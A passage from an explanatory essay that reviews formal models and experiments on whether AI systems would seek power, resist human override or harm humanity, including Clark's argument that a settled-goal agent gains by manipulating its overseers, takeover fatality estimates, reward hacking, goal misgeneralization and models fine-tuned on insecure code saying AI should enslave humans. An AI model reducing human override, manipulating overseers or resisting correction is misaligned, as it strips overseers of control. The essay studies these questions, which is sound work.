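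Tarsney studies the same question with a "random agent", which maximises the expected value of a randomly generated objective. The random process must treat all outcomes alike and rule out no objectives in advance except those that score every outcome the same. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually get whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing. If the better position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the random agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

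Such clear comparisons are rare, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover every pair and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to take. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over four possible endings. The first option lets the agent rule out one ending, leaving the others with a probability of one third each. The second lets the agent raise one ending's probability to one half, leaving the others with one sixth each.

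| Objective | Expected score if the agent rules out one ending | Expected score if it boosts one ending |
|---|---|---|
| Three endings score 1 and one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One ending scores 1 and three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with almost any ending mainly tries to avoid the one bad ending, while an agent that is satisfied with almost none mainly tries to improve its chance of the one good ending. Neither option offers more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. To make a prediction, we need to know what kinds of objectives are likely.

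This difficulty shrinks if an option offers near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Absolute power would guarantee either agent in the table a score of 1. The agent that is hard to please would gain a lot, and the one that is easy to please would lose nothing, since it can already score 1 by ruling out the bad ending. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of reaching such power, unless they already expect to do well without it or would have to give up too much to attempt it. It may be relatively uninformative about systems in a world where many parties hold power and trying to gain more is risky. He also stresses that he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

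The result is therefore most useful to people who already expect an AI system to come within reach of controlling everything, and it gives them no more reason to expect it. However, Tarsney notes that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. A weak bias may matter a great deal if one agent's choice could be irreversible.

### Human override as a cost for any goal

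Clark claims to need no distribution over objectives, because *The Veto Variable* makes its argument for each goal separately. The argument treats the human power to override an AI as a cost. Suppose that the allocator would make 100 tonnes of aluminium if nobody interfered. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineers will step in, and this would cost 50 tonnes on average, it can expect only 95 tonnes. In general,

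expected achievement = X* − vL

where X* is what the agent would achieve without any override, v is the probability of an override, and L is the average loss if one happens. If the allocator could reduce v to 4 per cent at no cost, it could expect 98 tonnes. The same reasoning works for glass or chess, so any agent with such a goal has some reason to want overrides to be less likely. The argument rests on these premises:

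1. The agent maximises how far it can expect to achieve its goal.
2. The goal takes time, and achieving it requires the agent to keep running with the same goal.
3. Humans can override the agent at any time, and an override would on average set the goal back.
4. The agent treats its goal as settled. It sees no chance that an override could teach it something about the goal or catch one of its mistakes.
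5. The goal does not, by its nature, require humans to exist and do well.

So the premises include a lack of concern for humans. The class of goals is wider than the indifferent objectives of the resource models, because it includes goals that mention people but that an empty world would satisfy, such as minimising human suffering, one of Clark's examples. The premise about settled goals also assumes a lack of regard for human judgement. Clark accepts that an agent unsure of its goal can do better by leaving the off switch alone, if it treats a human's decision to use the switch as evidence about what the goal should be.

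Clark states these conditions and calls the basic claim "nearly analytic" once they are in place. In a small experiment that supports this description, Clark gave eight AI models from different developers a bare statement of premises about a settled goal and a standing human override, and asked what followed. In most of their answers, six of the eight reasoned, without relying on what the goal was, that the override was a disadvantage and that the agent therefore had reason to make overrides less likely or less damaging. The conclusion is thus easy to reach from the premises, but as Clark says, that establishes nothing about what any deployed system wants.

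The argument applies to any single goal that meets the conditions, so it doesn't require choosing a distribution over goals. But applying it to a real system requires estimating how likely the system is to have such a goal, which again depends on training. Clark conjectures that settled goals are the default, but concedes that the present evidence, on balance, suggests otherwise.

Clark also considers agents that value people. A goal that requires human welfare rules out killing everyone, but it may not rule out manipulating the few people who can override the agent. Clark supposes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators. Even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare, total human welfare would fall by about one part in 400,000. If the agent's goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, any larger gain would outweigh that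 loss.

This is the more interesting half of the paper, because the agent's objective gives everyone's welfare full weight and people still lose control. But the result again depends on what the objective leaves out. The result assumes that only the manipulated overseers are worse off. If the objective also counts everybody's interest in having a say over the systems that govern them, the loss falls on all 8.1 billion people rather than a few overseers, so it is no longer negligible. The result also assumes that the agent expects no benefit from having its mistakes corrected. An agent that expected such a benefit would lose something by silencing its overseers, however few there were.

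### From keeping options to discarding people

None of this shows that an AI would get rid of humanity. Clark lists four ways an agent could respond to the threat of an override: tolerate it, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. An agent that removes people loses whatever they supply. In the example above, the risk of an override lowers the allocator's output by 5 tonnes. If the residents' work and repairs add 40 tonnes, removing them would lower output by 35 tonnes, even if removal took no resources and were certain to succeed. The allocator would still benefit from fewer overrides, but it would have good reason to keep the residents.

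The theorems of Turner and colleagues are further from the conclusion, because they model one agent and nobody else. A preference for keeping options open can even protect things. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot in a room with a vase, and suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Killing people is at least as hard to undo, so the same preference might protect them. But people, unlike vases, can switch the robot off and use things it might want, so the protection may not last.

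One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all defer if anyone asked for something else. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He suggests that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

To show that an agent that seeks resources or options will also discard humans, an argument needs a further premise. It must show that the agent can get what it wants only at people's expense, and that the gain (r in the keep-or-drop rule) exceeds the sum of people's value to it as helpers (b) and the weight its objective gives their welfare (w). *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) states part of this premise informally. Turner writes that if designers misspecify the objectives of power-seeking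 agents, the agents will compete with humans and take resources from them, since "There are only so many resources to go around."

Land and energy on Earth are plausibly scarce, but that doesn't settle whether an agent gains more by taking them than by trading for them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any others around them. They say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking disempowers other agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model when an agent takes from a region it partly values, but they have to specify yields and a weight for that region. Including people in the model therefore requires the welfare weight that the counting method was meant to avoid.

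Turner's dissertation also gives a personal forecast of about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years. He writes that the thesis does not lay out the full case for this forecast. The theorems could not have supplied the figure either, because they don't include the probability that training produces a given objective or the point at which an agent would rather take from people than make deals with them.

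## Models that value human welfare only in part

One way to test the circularity charge is to give human welfare some weight and see whether the humans survive. In the simplest version of the Bit Universe, they survive once the weight passes a threshold. But human welfare in that version is a single quantity with one weight. People value many things, and an objective can include some and leave out others.

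### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's objective counts only J of them, where J is less than L. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

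The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

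Suppose that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system shifts resources evenly from the two omitted attributes to the two counted ones:

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
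| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score on the objective rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because revenue and quality started low, but then falls below its starting level. Designers who watched only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose that diversity were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue, which would raise its score, so it could not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this "not surprising" and point out that the final state need not be a bad one. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is bad:

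- The objective omits at least one thing that people value.
- More of any attribute always uses up resources.
- The robot keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or bad for people.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

For any level of total value, however low, if these conditions hold and the floor is low enough for that level, the robot ends at or below it whichever route it takes.

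Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition about resources, more well-being can never make more revenue feasible. This is a strong condition. It rules out cases like the town with the smelter, where lighting the homes brought in workers and so made more aluminium possible. The omitted attributes therefore have no instrumental value in their model, and the b of the keep-or-drop rule is missing. If a real site's users left when the community turned nasty, there would be a reason to protect well-being even if the site's objective ignored it.

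The condition about changing the world too far rules out trades that people would accept indefinitely. If total value were revenue plus diversity, and the two together could not exceed 10, the robot could keep trading one for the other and the total would stay at 10. People are harmed only if they lose more from each further cut than they gain from each further addition, as most people do with food or friendship.

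A NeurIPS reviewer took the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) to mean roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. This summary fairly describes the role of the floor, which the modeller chooses. In the table, the floor is zero and the site ends up only slightly worse than it began. If the omitted attribute were breathable air, the same proof would imply that everyone dies. But the summary leaves out the condition on trade-offs, which explains why the robot goes to the bad part of the space.

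### Correcting the objective along the way

The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study are less predictable than the bad result. One is to forbid the robot to change any attribute its objective omits. The objective can then exactly match what people want, because everything it leaves out stays as it was. But the robot has to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

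Another remedy lets people look at the world at regular intervals and then give the robot a new objective or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for very little revenue before anyone looked. The only safe policy then is to switch it off immediately.

The result improves if the robot never wastes resources, taking from an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to raise a counted one. People can then choose to count the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the table, these are revenue and quality, where a little more spending adds about seven times as much value as it would on diversity or well-being. That advantage is gone when all four attributes are at 5. If people stop the robot there, the total is 20, the highest the constraint allows. The objective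 is therefore a good one for a while, but leaving it in place lowers the total to 14.1.

This remedy requires a robot that changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and that does not interfere with their ability to correct it. The theorems on power-seeking give reasons to doubt that a robot would meet the second condition. The remedy also requires people to see what is happening to every attribute. The recommender's designers left out well-being because they could hardly measure it, but they would need some measure of it to know when to stop.

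### A missing necessity and a lethal extra

Growiec and Prettner carry the same mechanism over to a whole economy. In their Failure Mode 2, people need two kinds of consumption, C₁ and C₂, and the AI's objective counts only C₁:

maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C₁(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

C₂ might be fresh water, oxygen, a nutrient or a survivable air temperature. Providing it reduces output and adds nothing to the AI's objective, so the AI cuts it to its minimum. Unlike in Failure Mode 1, the budget still includes the resources needed to keep people alive, so the AI has a choice and the deaths result from that choice.

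The failure can come late if no technology yet exists for producing C₁ without C₂, as when food crops need the same fresh water that people drink. People then live well until the AI discovers such a technology, so humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is the expected time until that discovery.

Growiec and Prettner write total consumption as C₁ + C₂. With a plain sum, people could replace lost water with more of something else and be no worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition excludes this kind of endless one-for-one trade. The loss is fatal because Growiec and Prettner describe C₂ as crucial for survival, not because of the formula, since they again set the survival probability by hand.

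Failure Mode 3 leaves nothing out. The objective counts everything people need and also a further good, C†, that kills them, such as a lethal virus or a new drug that produces addictive bliss. Growiec and Prettner note that C† could be a luxury for the AI, which it makes only when output is large. For example, suppose that the AI divides output Y between C and C† to maximise

log C + log(C† + 10)

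While output Y is below 10, the best amount of the lethal good, C†, is zero. Above 10, half of every further unit goes to C†. If output starts at 1 and grows by 30 per cent a year, the AI makes no C† for eight years and begins in the ninth. Until then, it divides output exactly as it would if its objective counted only human consumption, so observing those decisions could not show which objective it has.

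Even an objective that values only human welfare needs a rule for combining the welfare of different people. Growiec and Prettner compare adding up everyone's utility, averaging it, and considering only the person who is worst off. The rules give very different results when the optimiser can control population size. With 100 units of consumption and logarithmic utility, total utility is highest with 37 people who get 2.7 units each, while average utility is highest with one person who gets all 100. Growiec and Prettner remark that averaging could lead to anything from birth control policies to killing.

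### Means mistaken for ends

An objective can also go wrong by valuing something people want, but for the wrong reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which of these is true.

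They then build a world with three states, which we can call waiting, preparation and success. Each step is worth 0 to the human in waiting, −1 in preparation and M in success. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the waiting state does so with probability ε. From preparation it can move to success or stay, and from success it always returns to waiting. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

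Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A round trip takes 100 steps of waiting on average, plus one of preparation and one of success. It earns the human 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 points per step, which is the best possible rate.

Now suppose that the agent's reward function is right about waiting and success but gives preparation M/20, or 5 points, instead of the true value of −1. Under this function, a round trip earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1 per step, while staying in preparation earns 5 per step. An optimal agent therefore stays in preparation forever, which costs the human a point at every step and is the worst possible behaviour in this world.

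| Chance of leaving the waiting state | Agent's score per step from round trips | Agent's score per step from endless preparation | What the agent does | What the human gets per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.03 | 5 | Prepares for ever | −1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8.75 | 5 | Makes round trips | 8.25 |

The same mistake does no harm when the agent can return to success quickly. With M/20 for preparation, the switch comes when the chance is 1 in 19. Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to a world where the valuable state is hard to revisit and the agent can stay indefinitely in an unpleasant state that leads to it.

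The confusion is measured by β, the share of the agent's reward function that comes from how promising a state is instead of how good it is in itself. β ranges from 0 (no confusion) to 1 (total confusion). In the example with M = 100 and ε = 1/100, giving preparation 5 points corresponds to a β of about 6 per cent, and anything above about 2 per cent is enough to trap the agent. The main theorem guarantees the worst outcome whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 1 per cent, that means a chance of less than 1 in 300 and a prize of more than 90,000. So "slight" confusion is enough only if success is sufficiently rare and valuable, and the theorem covers only this model world.

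Designers can introduce this confusion without making it themselves. A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to their answers. This method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. But someone who sees an agent reach for a key will probably favour that clip because of the door the key opens. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, with perfect foresight and unlimited data, the fitted reward function measures how promising each state is rather than how good it is. In their three-state world, if ε is small, an optimal agent with this reward function gets stuck in preparation for nearly any value of the prize above 1.

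They also apply the idea to shutdown. If people want a system to switch itself off, and the reward function rewards each step towards doing so, the system may earn more by taking such steps for ever than by finishing. It would then have a reason to stay on even if shutting down did not interfere with any other goal.

### How large a weight must be

Suppose an AI's objective includes a correct term for human survival, with weight w. The AI controls R units of resources, and keeping humans alive uses one of them. If the rest of the objective is linear in resources, the AI scores R − 1 + w by keeping the humans and R by discarding them, so it keeps them only if w is greater than 1, no matter how large R is.

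If the rest of the objective is logarithmic, each doubling of resources adds the same amount. The AI then keeps the humans if

log(R − 1) + w > log R

which requires a w of about 1/R. The thresholds for three objectives are:

| What the objective counts besides humans | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 |
| log R | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 − 1/R | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

The last row uses the more risk-averse of the two utility functions for which Growiec and Prettner give full tables. A point means something different in each row, so a weight of 0.01 in one row does not necessarily mean less concern than a weight of 1 in another. The important comparison is how the threshold changes along a row. An AI with a linear objective and a weight of 0.5 never spends the unit, however rich it gets. An AI with a logarithmic objective and a weight of 0.001 discards the humans if it has less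 than about 1,000 units, but would keep them above that level if they were still there.

The modeller therefore chooses the shape of the objective as well as the weight on human welfare, and either choice can decide the outcome. A linear objective suits a model about counting paperclips, and in such a model the AI never becomes more generous as its wealth grows. The mathematics gives no evidence about which shape, if any, training would produce.

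### Would slight concern be enough?

Soares, who co-wrote the regional model, also wrote *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. He adds to the regional model's point about energy that such an AI would enclose or dismantle the sun, and that it would want to stop people from building a rival. In reply to readers who expect the AI to care at least a little, he argues at the end that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as making it want everything people want.

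Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method based on human comparisons, replied that the post avoided the real issue. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. Because the gain would be so small, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and said people would spend more than that on many things they care little about, from the environment to the treatment of fictional characters.

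Christiano measures an AI's concern for humans by what it would give up for them. Preserving humanity would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, so a concern worth that much is enough whatever the shape of its objective. The shape does affect whether an AI would have such a concern. Christiano's comparison with people fits objectives with diminishing returns, where an agent with more resources loses less by giving up a small amount. An AI with a linear objective would lose just as much however rich it became, so it would have to value humanity more than the resources needed to preserve it.

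Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. His main worry was war between AI systems. Suppose two systems are fighting over 1,000 units, and sparing humans would lower one side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. That side would lose 100 units in expectation by sparing them, so a system with a linear objective would do so only if it gave human welfare a weight of more than 100. Christiano also thought that a weak AI might kill many people while taking power. He considered complete indifference to humans a possible but less likely cause.

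Soares agreed with more of this than his post suggested. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to build an improved version of humanity, which he did not count as survival. He noted that people who preserve a wilderness might also change it to suit their own tastes. The discussion continued under another of his posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where Christiano narrowed the dispute to whether an AI would care so little that it killed everyone. Soares granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that its kindness would take that form.

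Christiano and Soares disagree less about the size of the weight than about what it multiplies. The agent in the Bit Universe that turned an alternating pattern into a row of 1s had a large weight on the human region. A larger weight or more wealth would only make such an agent more certain to carry out the unwanted improvement. Christiano's arithmetic is persuasive about how much an AI would give up by leaving people alone. But it doesn't show that an AI that cares about people would want to leave them alone, and Soares offers an analogy, not evidence, for thinking that it wouldn't.

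Ryan Greenblatt takes a middle position in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. None of these estimates comes from a model.

### Where the zero has gone

The circularity charge still applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and to Failure Mode 2. The modeller now gives zero weight to one part of human welfare instead of all of it, and the result depends on which part. This is still progress, because it is far easier to believe that designers will forget some part of human welfare than that they will forget people altogether.

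*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives further, independent reasons to expect omissions. It compares AI designers with people who write contracts, since both must turn what they want into a structure that guides someone else's behaviour. Contracts leave things out because drafting is costly, people make mistakes, and some terms are hard to enforce, and designers face similar obstacles. Yet most incomplete contracts do not end in disaster, because courts and custom fill many of the gaps and neither party can pursue the written terms without limit. The comparison is therefore much stronger support for the premise that objectives omit things than for the premise that nothing will make up for the omissions.

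A concern in the official summary of the NeurIPS reviews was how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The scores that developers use in training surely leave out things that people value, as the recommender's did. But the model also assumes that the finished system is indifferent to whatever the scores left out. For a system trained on human writing, that assumption is as doubtful as the Bit Universe's assumption of independent preferences.

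Of these models, Marklund and colleagues' is the least open to the objection that its result was built in. Their reward function omits nothing that people value. In their result about learning from comparisons, the error in the learned reward function arises from how people choose and how the training method interprets their choices, and investigators can check both. They still assume a world in which the error is harmful and an agent that maximises the learned reward function perfectly.

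Trained agents have sometimes behaved much as that assumption predicts. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which agents learned Atari games from reward functions fitted to human judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The fitted reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely and never got the key.

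## Experiments on systems whose goals come from training

A modeller who gives human welfare a weight of zero may only want to see what follows from that assumption. But some people also mean the zero as a prediction, because they expect training to produce systems that do not value people for their own sake. Researchers can gather evidence on that prediction by training a system and studying what it pursues.

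Researchers can't look up how much weight a trained network gives to human welfare. They have to infer what it values from what it does in situations its training didn't cover, or from its answers to questions, and both methods can mislead them.

### What reward does to a learner

Mikulik warns against treating the training reward as a system's goal. Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that trained systems will usually not make reward their main goal. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for spotting trash and steering towards it.

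Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button if it later works out what the button does, because training has strengthened computations about trash and none about button presses. A robot that cared about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could train the robot to stop caring about tidying.

Turner argues that training doesn't have to produce systems that seek reward just because it selects for high reward, since it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward, as the red doors did in Mikulik's mazes. Theorems guarantee optimal behaviour from some learning methods, but their conditions fail for a learner that doesn't try everything. Turner says that a person whose brain met those conditions would end up travelling across the world to take cocaine.

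His claim covers only a common family of training methods, and he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for current chatbots. He also expects capable systems to care a little about reward, as many people seem to care about pleasure.

An early critical comment on the essay agreed that trained systems probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted that they depart from reward-seeking in the particular ways Turner described. Such doubts are reasonable because engineers keep the training methods that produce high scores, and scoring is rarely perfect. If an automatic check gives full marks to a program that passes its tests without doing the task, a system that works out what the check rewards will outscore one that tries to do the task, and each success strengthens the habit. This doesn't refute Mikulik's more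 modest point that a system trained on a reward need not seek it.

The reward used in training does not determine the welfare weight, or how much the trained system cares about people, whether that reward leaves out human welfare or favors treating people well.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed how far a learned goal can depart from the reward. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and looks for a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the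 end of the level.

Such results need to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. But coins often lie in the agent's path, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the coin was out of its way, the trained agent kept moving right.

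The system was rewarded only for getting the coin, yet the coin had little or no part in the goal it learned. So developers can reward a system for something throughout training and still get a system that doesn't pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in training runs with different random starting points. "Get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well, but the agents repeatedly learned to go right, presumably because it was easier. This is hard to reconcile with Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random from the goals that fit.

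In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze was given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether shape or colour mattered, and the network favoured colour.

In CoinRun, agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

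To do the same for human welfare, developers would need training situations in which what is good for people differs from what merely looks good, and the people or programs scoring the system would have to notice the difference. This seems feasible for everyday requests. It is much harder for situations in which a system really could do without people, because developers can only stage those, and a capable system might recognise the staging.

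### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The CoinRun agent was trained only on its game, but a language model learns a great deal about people and what they value before it is trained with rewards. It may therefore start with something closer to concern for people. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that this concern can be fragile.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment that used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The examples showed an assistant answering requests with code that contained security holes. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised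 in programming.

The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original examples trained the models to act like someone who quietly harms the people they work for, and that the models had learned the rest of such a character's behavior from human writing.

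The experiment suggests that a model's concern for people is not secure once learned. The examples did not mention humanity, but training on them changed the models' statements about it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats this as an erosion of earlier safety training. If so, the models' good conduct depends partly on safety training whose effects later training can weaken.

However, these answers read more like hostility, which human writing portrays at length, than like a welfare weight of zero. An indifferent system would have no reason to talk about enslaving anyone unless that served some other purpose. The answers fit a system that has learned human values along with their opposites better than one that never learned them. A model that writes like a villain when asked a general question also won't necessarily behave like one when given a task.

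### Asking models what they prefer

Another approach is to ask models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events or states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model might favour whichever came first.

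They then looked for a scale of value that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ uses the standard bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability, with 0 giving 50 per cent. If x scores 1 point more than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick x about 92 per cent of the time.

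Such a scale fitted the choices of larger language models better. Circular preferences, like those behind Omohundro's drive from Memphis to New York to Chicago and back, became rare as models grew, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

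Some of the choices concerned human lives. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives as

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where a and b depend on the country. The curves let them compute exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also put GPT-4o's own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

These exchange rates between lives are disturbing, but an objective with a welfare weight of zero would not produce consistent rates, because it would be indifferent to how many people survive. Taken at face value, the choices suggest that these models give human lives a positive weight, which training has distributed among people in ways the developers presumably did not intend.

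Larger models tended to reject outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. But larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed in future. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show current models actively resisting such changes. They made such a change themselves with little trouble, raising a small Llama model's agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent by fine-tuning it on the assembly's choices.

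### How much the question decides

If someone is forced to choose which of two strangers to save, we wouldn't conclude from the choice that they rank strangers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) raises this problem for the exchange rates. GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when the experimenters let it answer that it had no preference, but a ranking of countries appeared when they gave it a four-point scale with no neutral answer.

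*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar test of 24 models. When the models could answer questions about their preferences with "equal preference" or "depends", which a forced choice does not allow, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Still, a neutral answer is ambiguous. A model might refuse to choose between saving Americans and saving Japanese people because it cares about neither group or because it cares about both equally. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that models rank nationalities much more than it weakens the claim that they value lives at all. To test the second claim, an experimenter could ask a model to choose between saving lives and saving something of no moral importance, while still allowing a neutral answer.

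*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B, as it should. The researchers took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each, forming a ladder of seven steps from least to most attractive. The model chose between every step and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A ladder passes against a given unrelated outcome if the model never picks a higher step less often than a lower one.

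| Model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is so strict that a model fails if it picks the fourth step in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in 9, even if everything else is in order. The largest model's failure rate of 41 per cent with reasoning therefore doesn't mean that its choices are chaotic. But the middle-sized model did best, which counts against the idea that preferences steadily become more coherent as models grow, and time to reason helped more than size did.

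A related result concerns the preferences that models attribute to other people. Agents that shop or plan for someone may ask a language model how much that person would pay for various things. If the model answers £30 for a lamp and £20 for a vase, it should also answer that the person would pay £10 to swap the vase for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function faithfully reproduces such answers. This is not evidence about what the models themselves value, but it shows that a model can answer questions about value fluently without using a stable scale.

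### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Even perfectly coherent answers would matter little if they did not affect anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for such an effect in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first collected the models' forced choices about political policies and about saving the lives of members of various religions, nationalities and animal species. The choices were highly coherent, and rankings fitted to them predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average.

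The experimenters then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told it that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition, and they varied only the outcome. Three AI judges, who saw neither the outcome nor the ranking, compared the results. If the models' stated preferences influenced their effort, their work should have been better when the outcome was one they had ranked highly. The experimenters also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the models' work could change at all.

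| The two prompts compared | How often the judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its best, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful, or there is no sponsor | 40.5% |

With ties left out, the result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Zhou and Ackerman report that preferred outcomes also did not improve the work compared with offering no outcome at all. Urging the models did improve it, so they had room to do better. This counts against the explanation that the models did their best for any good cause, so that saving more favoured lives made no difference.

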